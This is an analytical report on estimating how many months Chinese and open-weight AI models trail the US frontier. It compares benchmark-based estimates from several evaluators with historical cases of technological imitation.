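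None of these figures is a lag, so to estimate one, CAISI looked for an American model about as capable as V4 Pro. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on August 7, 2025, a little over eight months before V4 Pro, and CAISI reports a lag of about eight months. Over that time the American frontier rose about 460 points, or 54 a month. If it had risen half as fast, the same 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 could have meant a lag of 17 months.

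DeepSeek's own results give a lag of about two months. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February and March. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one of these benchmarks, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it was running the model properly. The disagreement comes from the tests. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. On the other three it was more than 30 points behind:

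| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |

CAISI keeps PortBench private and used a non-public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so developers could not easily have trained on either. It also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. Eight months is therefore the better estimate of V4 Pro's general lag. But the estimate depends on how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 made up a fifth of the total because it was the only test of abstract reasoning.

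### A percentage is not a number of months

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the field, put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in 2026. That sounds like a dead heat, but it cannot tell a forecaster how many months separate the two. To get months, one has to convert the percentage into points and divide by the rate at which the frontier gains points, and both numbers depend on the scale. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. The same 2.7 percent would then mean very different delays:

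| Scale | Top score | 2.7 percent of it | Frontier's pace | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | 1,260 | 34 points | 54 points a month | Under 3 weeks |
| Epoch AI's index, June 2026 | 162 | 4.4 points | 14 points a year | Almost 4 months |
| Epoch AI's index, non-reasoning models, February 2025 | 138 | 3.7 points | 6 points a year | Over 7 months |

The percentage gap between two scores also depends on where the scale starts. V4 Pro's score is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's. Adding 1,000 points to every score would change none of CAISI's predictions, but it would reduce the gap to 20 percent.

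News reports often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models trailed by 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. It attributes much of the change to GLM-5.2, which CAISI placed six months behind. The two findings are compatible because the frontier can be only a few percent above the follower's level even if it passed that level half a year ago.

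### Kimi K3, looking back and looking forward

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30. scaling01 points out that the list included no hacking or long-document tests and no serious mathematics. Epoch AI's index covers a broader range, and in its data from September 1, K3 falls between two American models:

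| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 156.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 157.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 158.6 |

No frontier model had exactly K3's score, because the frontier moves in jumps. The frontier passed K3's score between February 5 and March 5, so K3's backward-looking gap is 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 got the same range from a preliminary score. Using a smooth line through each country's best models, scaling01 got a gap of 6.1 months.

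The uncertainty in K3's score widens this range. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The frontier reached the bottom of that interval in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, so the gap could be anywhere from three to seven months, even if the American scores were exact.

Using the index from the firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of that index, and K3 is good at both. scaling01 considers the index a guide to everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch AI's index for general capability.

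A forecaster often needs the forward-looking gap instead. To compare the two gaps, let c_A(t) and c_B(t) be the best scores that leader A and follower B have reached by date t. As before, T_A(c) and T_B(c) are the dates on which each first reaches level c. Then

backward-looking gap = t − T_A(c_B(t))

forward-looking gap = T_B(c_A(t)) − t

If both developers' scores rise at constant rates, the backward-looking gap is the score gap divided by the leader's rate, and the forward-looking gap is the score gap divided by the follower's rate. The forward-looking gap is therefore longer than the backward-looking gap if the follower is improving more slowly than the leader, shorter if it is improving faster, and equal if their rates are the same.

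scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026 and which scaling01 estimates at 161 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's own trend reached 161 on December 23, 2026, a forward-looking gap of 8.6 months, and Z.ai's trend reached it a week later. The trend for all leading Chinese models took 11 months, with a 90 percent interval of about 9 to 14.

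The usual summary, that K3 was five months behind looking back and 8 to 11 months behind looking forward, combines figures that start from different dates. K3's gap is counted back from July, while the forecasts start from April 7, when the best Chinese model was GLM-5.1, with a score of about 151. GLM-5.1 was ten points below Mythos Preview, a gap that would take almost nine months to close at Moonshot's average pace of 13.8 points a year. By mid-July, K3 had narrowed the gap to 3.7 points. At the same pace, closing the rest would have taken until late October, for a forward-looking gap of about six and a half months.

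In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the later Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, which also suggests that December was too late. But those tests cover only hacking, so they do not show when a Chinese model reached 161 on a general index.

### The published estimates

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds the closed model whose results most resemble the follower's, instead of using the common scale described above. The four-month figure for GLM-5.2 comes from 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and the match held at all four levels of difficulty. The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than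 short tasks.

AISI's headline lag of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on that test.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide recent history into eras that each begin with a breakthrough by a closed model, and measure how long open-weight models took to match it. For reasoning models, they find that an updated DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, after 8.5 months. For models that work as agents, they find gaps of 4.8 months from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6 and six months from GPT-5.2 to GLM-5.2. These forward-looking gaps have already closed, so measuring them requires no forecast. However, they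 cover only what followed the breakthroughs that Cloutier and colleagues selected, and the benchmarks differ for each era. Their observation that the catch-up time halves from one era to the next is based on three eras.

Another approach sets thresholds on each benchmark, about every five percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first passes a threshold to when an open-weight model does. By this measure, based on about 110 such crossings on 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in spring 2026 were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

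| Source and date | Comparison | What counts as a match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight model and frontier, 2023 to October 2025 | No statistically significant difference | 3.5 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American model since 2023 | Within one index point | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five domains | Similar score | 8 |
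| Threshold crossings, spring 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, 17 benchmarks | Passing the same threshold | 8 to 10 private, 4 to 6 public |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model and frontier, January to May 2026 | Ahead in at least 5% of resamples | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Similar score | 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Similar results | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for models of January to September 2025 |
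| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | Between two neighboring scores | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Open-weight models and the closed models that opened each era | Equal or higher combined score | 8.5 for reasoning, 4.8 and 6 for agents |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | Frontier's past level on a hacking index | 6 to 7 |

### How the tests change the answer

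A model's lag can differ from one benchmark to another. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. On a high-school mathematics contest, it scored 93 percent and beat GPT-5, which was three months old, so its lag was at most three months. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, it solved 40 percent of the tasks, while GPT-5 solved 74 percent. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, solved 47 percent, so Kimi K2 Thinking's lag on Cybench was more than five months.

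Some tests can no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8. DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025 had already reached 87.5. A forecaster relying on this benchmark would find almost no gap among the three models.

The follower's lag is usually longer on private tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models, and suggests that open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. Developers can raise a score by training on tasks that resemble a benchmark, even if they never use its actual questions. Testing errors could also explain part of the difference. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI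 ruled this out for V4 Pro by running the model on its own cloud servers, and still found a lag of eight months.

Even a well-designed evaluation can be hard to convert into a lag in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 attempts at breaking Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The strongest models did so on 20 of 41 tasks on average. The two institutes did not convert this gap into a lag. Their overall hacking score for K3 had a wide margin of error because it rested on that one benchmark.

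A measured lag can also shrink because the tests changed. CAISI found a lag of eight months for V4 Pro in May and six for GLM-5.2 in July. The two models scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI published results for both. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, an American model released four months after GPT-5. The July evaluation left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added the Chrome benchmark. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking, but some of the two-month improvement probably came from the change of tests.

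Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined benchmarks, but the team still prefers Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better tools around Fable 5 and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

### Why eight points came out as four months

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of eight index points, or four months. This seems to contradict Epoch's own trend of 14 points a year. At that rate, eight points takes almost seven months.

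Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. An open-weight model can therefore have a lower score than the frontier model and still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

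The 5 percent rule probably shortens the measured lag of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, by more than three months. In the data for that estimate, K2.5 scored 148.2, with an interval of 145 to 155, and GPT-5 scored 150. If K2.5 has to beat GPT-5's score, its lag runs from August 7, 2025, when GPT-5 moved the frontier past it. Under the 5 percent rule, K2.5 probably counts as GPT-5's equal, and its lag then runs only from November 18, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro moved the frontier clearly higher.

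The remaining difference, between six months and seven, is small enough to come from rounding and from variation in the frontier's pace. The trend of 14 points a year is an average over almost two years, and progress over a few months can be faster or slower. Epoch AI also calculated the trend from later data, after the scores had changed. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 in the May data to 161.7 in September, although the model was the same. Even a correct conversion from points to months is therefore approximate.

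The 5 percent rule is a reasonable way to estimate how recent a frontier model the follower might plausibly equal. But it favors the follower, especially when the data are poor, because a model with only a few benchmark results has a wide interval and can more easily count as equal to a stronger one. The six-month figure is better for forecasting when a rival will probably catch up.

### Averages over days, averages over scores

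Epoch AI observes that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and that the gap between China and the US closely resembles the gap between open-weight and closed models. Yet it puts the average gap at seven months for China and 3.5 months for open-weight models, over much the same years.

Much of this difference probably comes from the averaging. For the open-weight figure in October 2025, Epoch AI averaged over scores, so each point on the index counted equally. For China, it averaged over days, so a long wait for a better model counted on every day it lasted. By December 2025, for instance, no Chinese model had outscored OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. The open-weight group also included Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American model, which matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a month after Sonnet's release in June 2024.

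The averages also give little evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind. Epoch AI's estimate rose from 3.5 months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026, but the first estimate had a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the second covered a different period and used a different method.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It is shortest on the day the follower releases a new model, then grows by a day every day until the follower's next improvement. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on July 16. By September 1 no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it, and the gap had grown to about six or seven months. CAISI, AISI and scaling01 measure the lag at the follower's release, while Epoch AI's averages over days include the time between improvements. The lag on a typical day is the release-day lag plus about half the usual time between the follower's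 improvements, which adds six weeks if they come every three months.

### Newer reports and a starting figure

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October 2026, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could lead to a lag of up to nine months. The two figures do not conflict, because the first is a difference in scores and the second is a warning about a possible delay, not a measurement of one.

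The most recent measurements in the table are from October, when Epoch AI found lags of six to seven months in hacking. In September, it found a lag of about seven months on its benchmark of photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, a skill that few developers are likely to have trained for.

Six months is a reasonable starting estimate of how far the best Chinese or open-weight model trails the released frontier in general capability. It matches CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, the stricter version of Epoch AI's May estimate, and the trend scaling01 fitted after K3's release. Most results for particular kinds of task fall between four and ten months. The estimate should be nearer four months if the task resembles a popular public benchmark, and nearer eight or ten if it is unfamiliar or takes many hours, because followers have done worst on such tasks. Counting unreleased models would make the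 gap longer if the leader holds back more than the follower.

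## Checking the estimate against past cases of copying

The six-month estimate rests on about three years of data from one industry, so a forecaster should compare it with how long rivals took to copy other inventions. The useful precedents are cases in which one organization set out to build what another had already built. The four-decade lags that Comin and Hobijn estimated for countries are a poor guide, because in their model a country waits until a new method is worth the cost of adopting it. A rival AI developer has already paid for researchers and computers, and it wants the leader's capability as soon as it hears about it.

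Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* gives figures for both adoption and imitation lags in American industry. It generally took more than ten years for all the major coal, steel, railroad and brewing firms to begin using important new techniques, such as the continuous mining machine. But in a sample of successful patented products, rivals had imitated 60 percent within four years of launch. Part of the difference arises because Mansfield measured adoption up to the last major firm, but imitation only up to the first rival.

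### What it took to imitate 48 products

The 60 percent figure comes from a 1981 study by Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, the first to measure what imitation costs. They chose 48 new products roughly at random from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products. For each of the other 14, the firm that developed the product estimated what imitating it would take.

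Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, defines imitation cost as everything the imitator spends on research, pilot plants, factories and starting up production and marketing, including the cost of inventing around a patent. Imitation time runs from the imitator's first applied research to its product launch.

On average, imitators spent 65 percent as much as the innovator and took 70 percent as long, but the spread was wide. The imitator's time was between 40 and 100 percent of the innovator's for only about half of the products. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development, often because the innovator had years of specialized experience that its patents did not reveal.

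The 70 percent is not a replication lag, because the clock starts when the imitator begins work. If the innovator needs N months from first research to launch, and the imitator begins s months after the innovator did, the imitator launches at s + 0.7N and the lag is

s + 0.7N − N = s − 0.3N

So the lag depends heavily on when the rival starts. For a 1985 article, Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learn about a firm's work. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and they knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. The table combines these results with the 70 percent average. It assumes that the innovator decides to develop the product when research begins, and that rivals hear of the decision after 15 months.

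| When the rival starts | Innovator took 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| On hearing of the decision | 11 months | 8 months | Under 1 month |
| At launch | 8 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| A year after launch, with full details | 20 months | 29 months | 46 months |

For a four-year project, a rival that heard of the decision and acted at once could launch at almost the same time as the innovator. Yet 40 percent of the successful patented products had no imitator after four years, so many rivals must have started much later or not at all. A rival can't learn just from hearing about a project whether it will be profitable, or gain the skill to carry it out.

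The middle row is the most natural comparison for AI. If a model takes a year to go from first research to release, and a rival starts work on the day of release, the average ratio gives a lag of about eight months, and the 40 to 100 percent band gives 5 to 12 months. The six-month estimate is within that range, but the one-year figure is an assumption, and some developers surely take longer.

Patents have a limited effect on this comparison. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent, and by about 30 percent for prescription drugs. They thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent. AI developers protect their methods mainly by secrecy, so the cases outside the drug industry are a closer match for AI.

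### How know-how reaches a rival

Secrecy is often partial, because engineers talk to each other. von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. At ten of them, staff routinely traded proprietary know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct competitors. A few firms even trained a competitor's workers for free. (The eleventh, Quanex, was in the sample because other firms had named it as an exception.)

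Engineers would not share information they thought was vital to their firm, and firms expected something of similar value in return for what they shared. One mill kept a minor rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade meeting. In a race, informal trading therefore helps firms that are close behind more than firms that have little to offer, and it spreads small improvements more readily than the improvement that gives the leader its advantage.

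### Bombs, satellites and missiles

Governments have tried harder than any company to keep rivals from copying them. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed over, as part of an argument about how large a lead one AI project might gain. The gaps between the two countries are approximate, and the last column shows how some of them change with a different test of success.

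| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's gap | With another test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 months | |
| Hydrogen bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1955 | 36 months | 9 months, to the Soviet test of 1953 that used some fusion |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 months | |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 month | 10 months, to the first American in orbit |
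| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 months | 15 months with the USSR first, counting long-range test flights |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months | |

The average gap is 26 months and the median is 20, but no case is near either number. Three gaps lasted four months or less and three lasted three years or more. In the short cases, both countries' programs were well advanced before either succeeded. The US, for example, had announced its satellite program in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The four-month gap therefore reflects two parallel programs finishing close together, and is weak evidence of how long a country would take to copy a satellite launcher without a program already under way.

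The fission bomb is the best evidence that a rival can know how something works long before it can make it. *Notes on Dark Sun*, which summarizes Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, describes how an American named Jordan inspected cargo bound for the Soviet Union and found a map of Oak Ridge, the secret uranium site, along with papers on uranium and heavy water. In 1945 the physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which their first bomb closely copied. They still needed four years to build it, largely because they had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Britain, whose scientists had helped design the American bomb at Los Alamos, did not test its own until 1952.

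Bostrom also mentions public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Cryptographers at a British intelligence agency worked out the main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. The lag was several years even though the invention was pure mathematics and needed no factories, probably in part because nobody outside the agency knew there was anything to copy. The public could not measure the lag until Britain revealed the earlier work decades later. A lab that keeps a capability entirely to itself might gain a similar advantage.

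### GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text on almost any subject. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces who matched it and how. Cottier used public documents and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience building large language models. His findings support several estimates of how long OpenAI's lead lasted.

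| Event | Date | Months after GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes Gopher, a better model | December 2020 | 7 |
| DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher | December 2021 | 19 |
| Meta publishes OPT-175B, a deliberate copy | May 2022 | 23 |
| Anyone can immediately download a clearly better model | Not by mid-November 2022 | More than 29 |

Someone who saw only published work would have thought for a year after December 2020 that DeepMind was still behind. OpenAI had also held back its paper, by about four months on Cottier's estimate. DeepMind took about 11 months, counting from when OpenAI could have published. The last row is Cottier's judgment, held with 90 percent confidence. OPT-175B did not meet that standard, because researchers had to apply for the weights and the model scored about 2 percent below GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks.

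DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but Cottier concludes that until GPT-3 succeeded, they had not realized how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. He estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have taken about six months to find this out, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. For developers further behind, the main obstacles were a lack of computing power and then a lack of skilled staff. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

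The copy was much cheaper than the original:

| Cottier's estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million | 0.14 |
| Computing cost including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million | 0.12 |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people | 0.44 |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days | 0.85 |

The time ratio is close to Mansfield's average of 0.70, but the cost ratio is far below his 0.65. The cost figures are not fully comparable, since Mansfield's include factories and marketing. More importantly, Meta trained on newer chips that were up to six times as efficient, so much of the saving came from waiting rather than copying. A developer that had matched GPT-3 within a few months would have saved much less.

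The project itself took only about a ninth of the 23 months, so for most of the delay Meta either had not started or had finished but not yet published. This agrees with the formula above, in which the follower's starting date can matter more than its speed.

Cottier's figures are rough. His 90 percent interval for GPT-3's total computing cost runs from $15 million to $130 million, and he warns that he generalized from a few cases in a narrow field. The study also covers a period when developers still published how they trained their models.

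### o1 and R1

DeepSeek caught up with o1 faster, even though OpenAI had kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the o1 preview and less than seven weeks after the full version, which came out on December 5, 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8 percent on a high-school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2 for the full o1. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7.

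Cloutier and colleagues' figure of 8.5 months is longer because R1 did not match the preview on their broader set of benchmarks until its May 2025 update. The lag for this episode therefore ranges from seven weeks to more than eight months, depending on which model versions and tests are used.

DeepSeek was able to build R1 quickly for two reasons. First, OpenAI had announced the central idea, teaching the model to reason by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and had shown that accuracy kept rising as the model reasoned for longer. Second, DeepSeek already had a strong general model, V3, so it only had to add the reasoning. It showed an early version in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's preview. DeepSeek may have been working on the problem before OpenAI announced anything, in which case R1 resembles the satellites more than the fission bomb.

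Epoch AI describes R1 as rivaling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. That is close to the ratio of their list prices at the time, $2.19 per million output tokens (word fragments) for R1 and $60 for o1, so it isn't comparable to Mansfield's 0.65. A low price shows that a model is cheap to run or that its owner accepts a small margin, but not how much the owner spent on catching up.

### Leads that nobody has closed

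Averaging the lag over completed copies gives too low an estimate, because it leaves out the leads that lasted longest. Mansfield's figure of 60 percent of products imitated within four years shows how large the error can be. If imitators arrive at a constant rate, that rate is −ln(0.4)/4, or 0.23 a year. The mean time to imitation is then 1/0.23, or about 4.4 years, and the median is three years. Averaging only the products imitated within four years would give 1.7 years.

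Bostrom's list has the same problem, because it contains only technologies that both superpowers eventually acquired. American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, and no other country has landed people there since. Adding this case to the six raises the median gap from 20 to 36 months and the average from 26 months to at least ten years. The Soviet Union abandoned its lunar program after its rocket repeatedly failed and the Americans had landed first. A lead can last because the follower stops trying. That seems unlikely for AI while the market is growing this fast, but a lead would also last if the follower ran out of money.

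A forecaster with a list of AI leads can correct the average for those still open by adding up the months that every lead has lasted so far and dividing by the number that rivals have closed. If three leads closed after five, six and nine months and a fourth is still open after eight, the average of the closed ones is 6.7 months, while the corrected average is 28/3, or 9.3. This again assumes that leads close at a constant rate. The median is safer when there are enough cases, because it can be calculated once half of the leads have closed, however long the rest last.

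The 1981 study used the innovators' own estimates for the 14 products that had no imitator. This avoids dropping the hardest cases, but a firm may misjudge how hard its own product is to copy. Mansfield considered the estimates reliable.

### How far the precedents apply to AI models

In one respect, AI models are easier to copy than most of these precedents, because a rival can examine them at once. Mansfield's firms typically took about a year to learn in detail how a competitor's product worked. A competitor can put thousands of questions to a new AI model on the day it is released, and may be able to train on the answers. If it already owns or can rent enough suitable chips, it also avoids a problem like the Soviet Union's with plutonium, because the computers that trained its last model can train the next one.

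Withholding training settings may protect a leading developer less than it seems. OpenAI and the other developers in Cottier's study published theirs, and he estimates that this saved an imitator about 8 percent of the computing cost. EleutherAI saved about a month by reusing GPT-3's settings. Knowing that an approach works saved more time, about six months in GPT-3's case, and a company can hardly sell a model while hiding what it can do. A leader that uses a new model only internally, however, can hide both its settings and its abilities. In 2022, Cottier was 70 percent confident that the top developers would publish less, and o1 confirmed this prediction.

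A shortage of computing power is the most likely reason for a long lag. It was the main obstacle for GPT-3's imitators, even when a final training run cost $12 million. If the next level of capability needs more chips than a follower can buy, the follower's position is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1945 than to DeepSeek's in 2024.

For a capable rival trying to match a released model, these cases support a lag of about 3 to 12 months, and six months is a reasonable middle estimate. Mansfield's ratio for a one-year project gives 5 to 12 months, Gopher took 7 to 11 months, and R1 took between seven weeks and 8.5 months. A lag of up to two years would not be surprising for a follower that starts late, as Meta did with OPT-175B. Lags of three to five years have occurred mainly when the follower had to build new physical infrastructure or started far behind. For a model released today, a reasonable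 probability for such long lags is perhaps 5 to 10 percent, although this is a judgment that no count of past cases can establish. They are more likely if the leader keeps the capability secret or if followers cannot get the chips.

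## Converting between countries, firms and models

"China is seven months behind" describes one firm at a time, because Epoch AI compares the best model from any Chinese developer with earlier American ones. That model came from Alibaba in the summer of 2025 and from Moonshot a year later, and the other Chinese developers were further behind. In "the average country adopted after 41 years", the figure is an average over countries, many with millions of possible users, and each country's lag is measured only up to its estimated first use.

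Both figures therefore depend on whoever came first in a country. They need to be converted before they can be used in a forecast about another firm or the typical person there.

### Building and using in seven countries

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, from November 2025, contains country figures for both frontier lag and adoption. One index measures how many months each country's best model is behind GPT-5, the best American model at the time, and another, the AI User Share, measures use. Only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and Waters (2026), in *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*, lists the lag for each. The table shows these lags beside the User Share for the first half of 2025.

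| Country | Months behind the frontier | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 26.3% |
| China | 5.3 | 15.4% |
| South Korea | 5.9 | 25.9% |
| France | 7.0 | 40.9% |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 | 36.4% |
| Canada | 7.8 | 33.5% |
| Israel | 11.6 | 33.9% |

The three countries closest to the frontier had the lowest use of the seven. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, where the largest shares of people used AI, had no model in the top 200. Use in one country can also grow because another country builds better models. Microsoft attributes part of South Korea's rapid growth in use to OpenAI's models getting better at Korean. On the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100.

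Each figure in the months column comes from a single model. CTech's *Israel among global AI leaders, Microsoft report* names DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus for China and AI21 Labs' Jamba Large 1.7 for Israel. KMJournal names EXAONE 4.0 for South Korea and Mistral Medium 1.2 for France. If AI21 had stopped training models, Israel's figure could have worsened within months, even though the country would still have had the same engineers and computers.

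The Asia Business Daily reported the Korean result as evidence that the country could build frontier-level models within six months. The result is for one LG model with 32 billion parameters. It doesn't show that LG could train a much larger model, or that another Korean firm could do as well.

Microsoft must have calculated the months from differences in scores rather than release dates, because EXAONE 4.0 came out in July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5. KMJournal describes the months as a forward-looking gap, the time each model would need to reach the top model's level, while CTech describes them as how far each model trails. A forecaster should therefore not average them with Epoch AI's figures. The months are also more than a year old, because Microsoft's January and May 2026 editions updated the usage figures but not the months.

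The United States ranked 24th in AI use at the end of 2025, with 28.3 percent of working-age people using it, although it led the world in frontier models and data centers. It rose to 21st in the first quarter of 2026, with 31.3 percent. Microsoft's newest report, published in September 2026, still ranked it 21st in the second quarter, with 33.0 percent, according to IT之家. Nam (2026) reports in *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* that the Emirates led with 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 percent.

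These ranks exaggerate small differences. At the end of 2025, only 0.4 percentage points separated the countries in 20th to 24th place. The US then gained three places by passing Denmark, Germany and Poland, and finished 0.3 points ahead of Poland. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reported a stall in a quarter when the US share rose by 1.7 points and only its rank was unchanged.

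A national share also averages over large differences within the country. Fortune (2026) reports that 73.7 percent of people in Williamsburg, Virginia, a college town, used AI. The national share in the United Arab Emirates was 70.1 percent at the time.

### The first, the average and the last follower

Suppose that five rivals are trying to match the leader and that each needs 12 months on average. Suppose also that their times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, which means that a rival still trying is as likely to succeed next month as it was in any earlier month. With five rivals trying, successes come five times as often as with one, so the first takes 12/5 = 2.4 months on average. Four rivals are then left, and the next success takes another 12/4 = 3 months. The waits keep growing as fewer rivals remain:

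| Follower | Months after the previous one | Months after the leader |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Second | 3 | 5.4 |
| Third | 4 | 9.4 |
| Fourth | 6 | 15.4 |
| Last | 12 | 27.4 |

If n rivals each need μ months on average, the first arrives after an average of μ/n months and the last after μ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). With five rivals averaging 12 months each, three forecasters could start from the same assumptions and report lags of 2.4, 12 and 27.4 months. The 2.4-month figure suits a question about when a dangerous capability will reach a second developer, and the 27.4-month figure suits a question about when all six developers will have it. The gap between these figures widens with more rivals. With ten, the first arrives after 1.2 months and the last after 35.

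Rivals' delays are correlated in practice, because rivals read the same papers, hire from one another and buy chips from the same few suppliers. Suppose six of the 12 months are a delay that all five share, such as waiting for a new generation of chips, and the other six are the average time each rival spends on its own work. On average, the first then arrives after 6 + 6/5 = 7.2 months and the last after 19.7. Doubling the number of rivals now brings the first arrival forward by only 0.6 months. If the whole delay is shared, all five arrive together, after 12 months on average.

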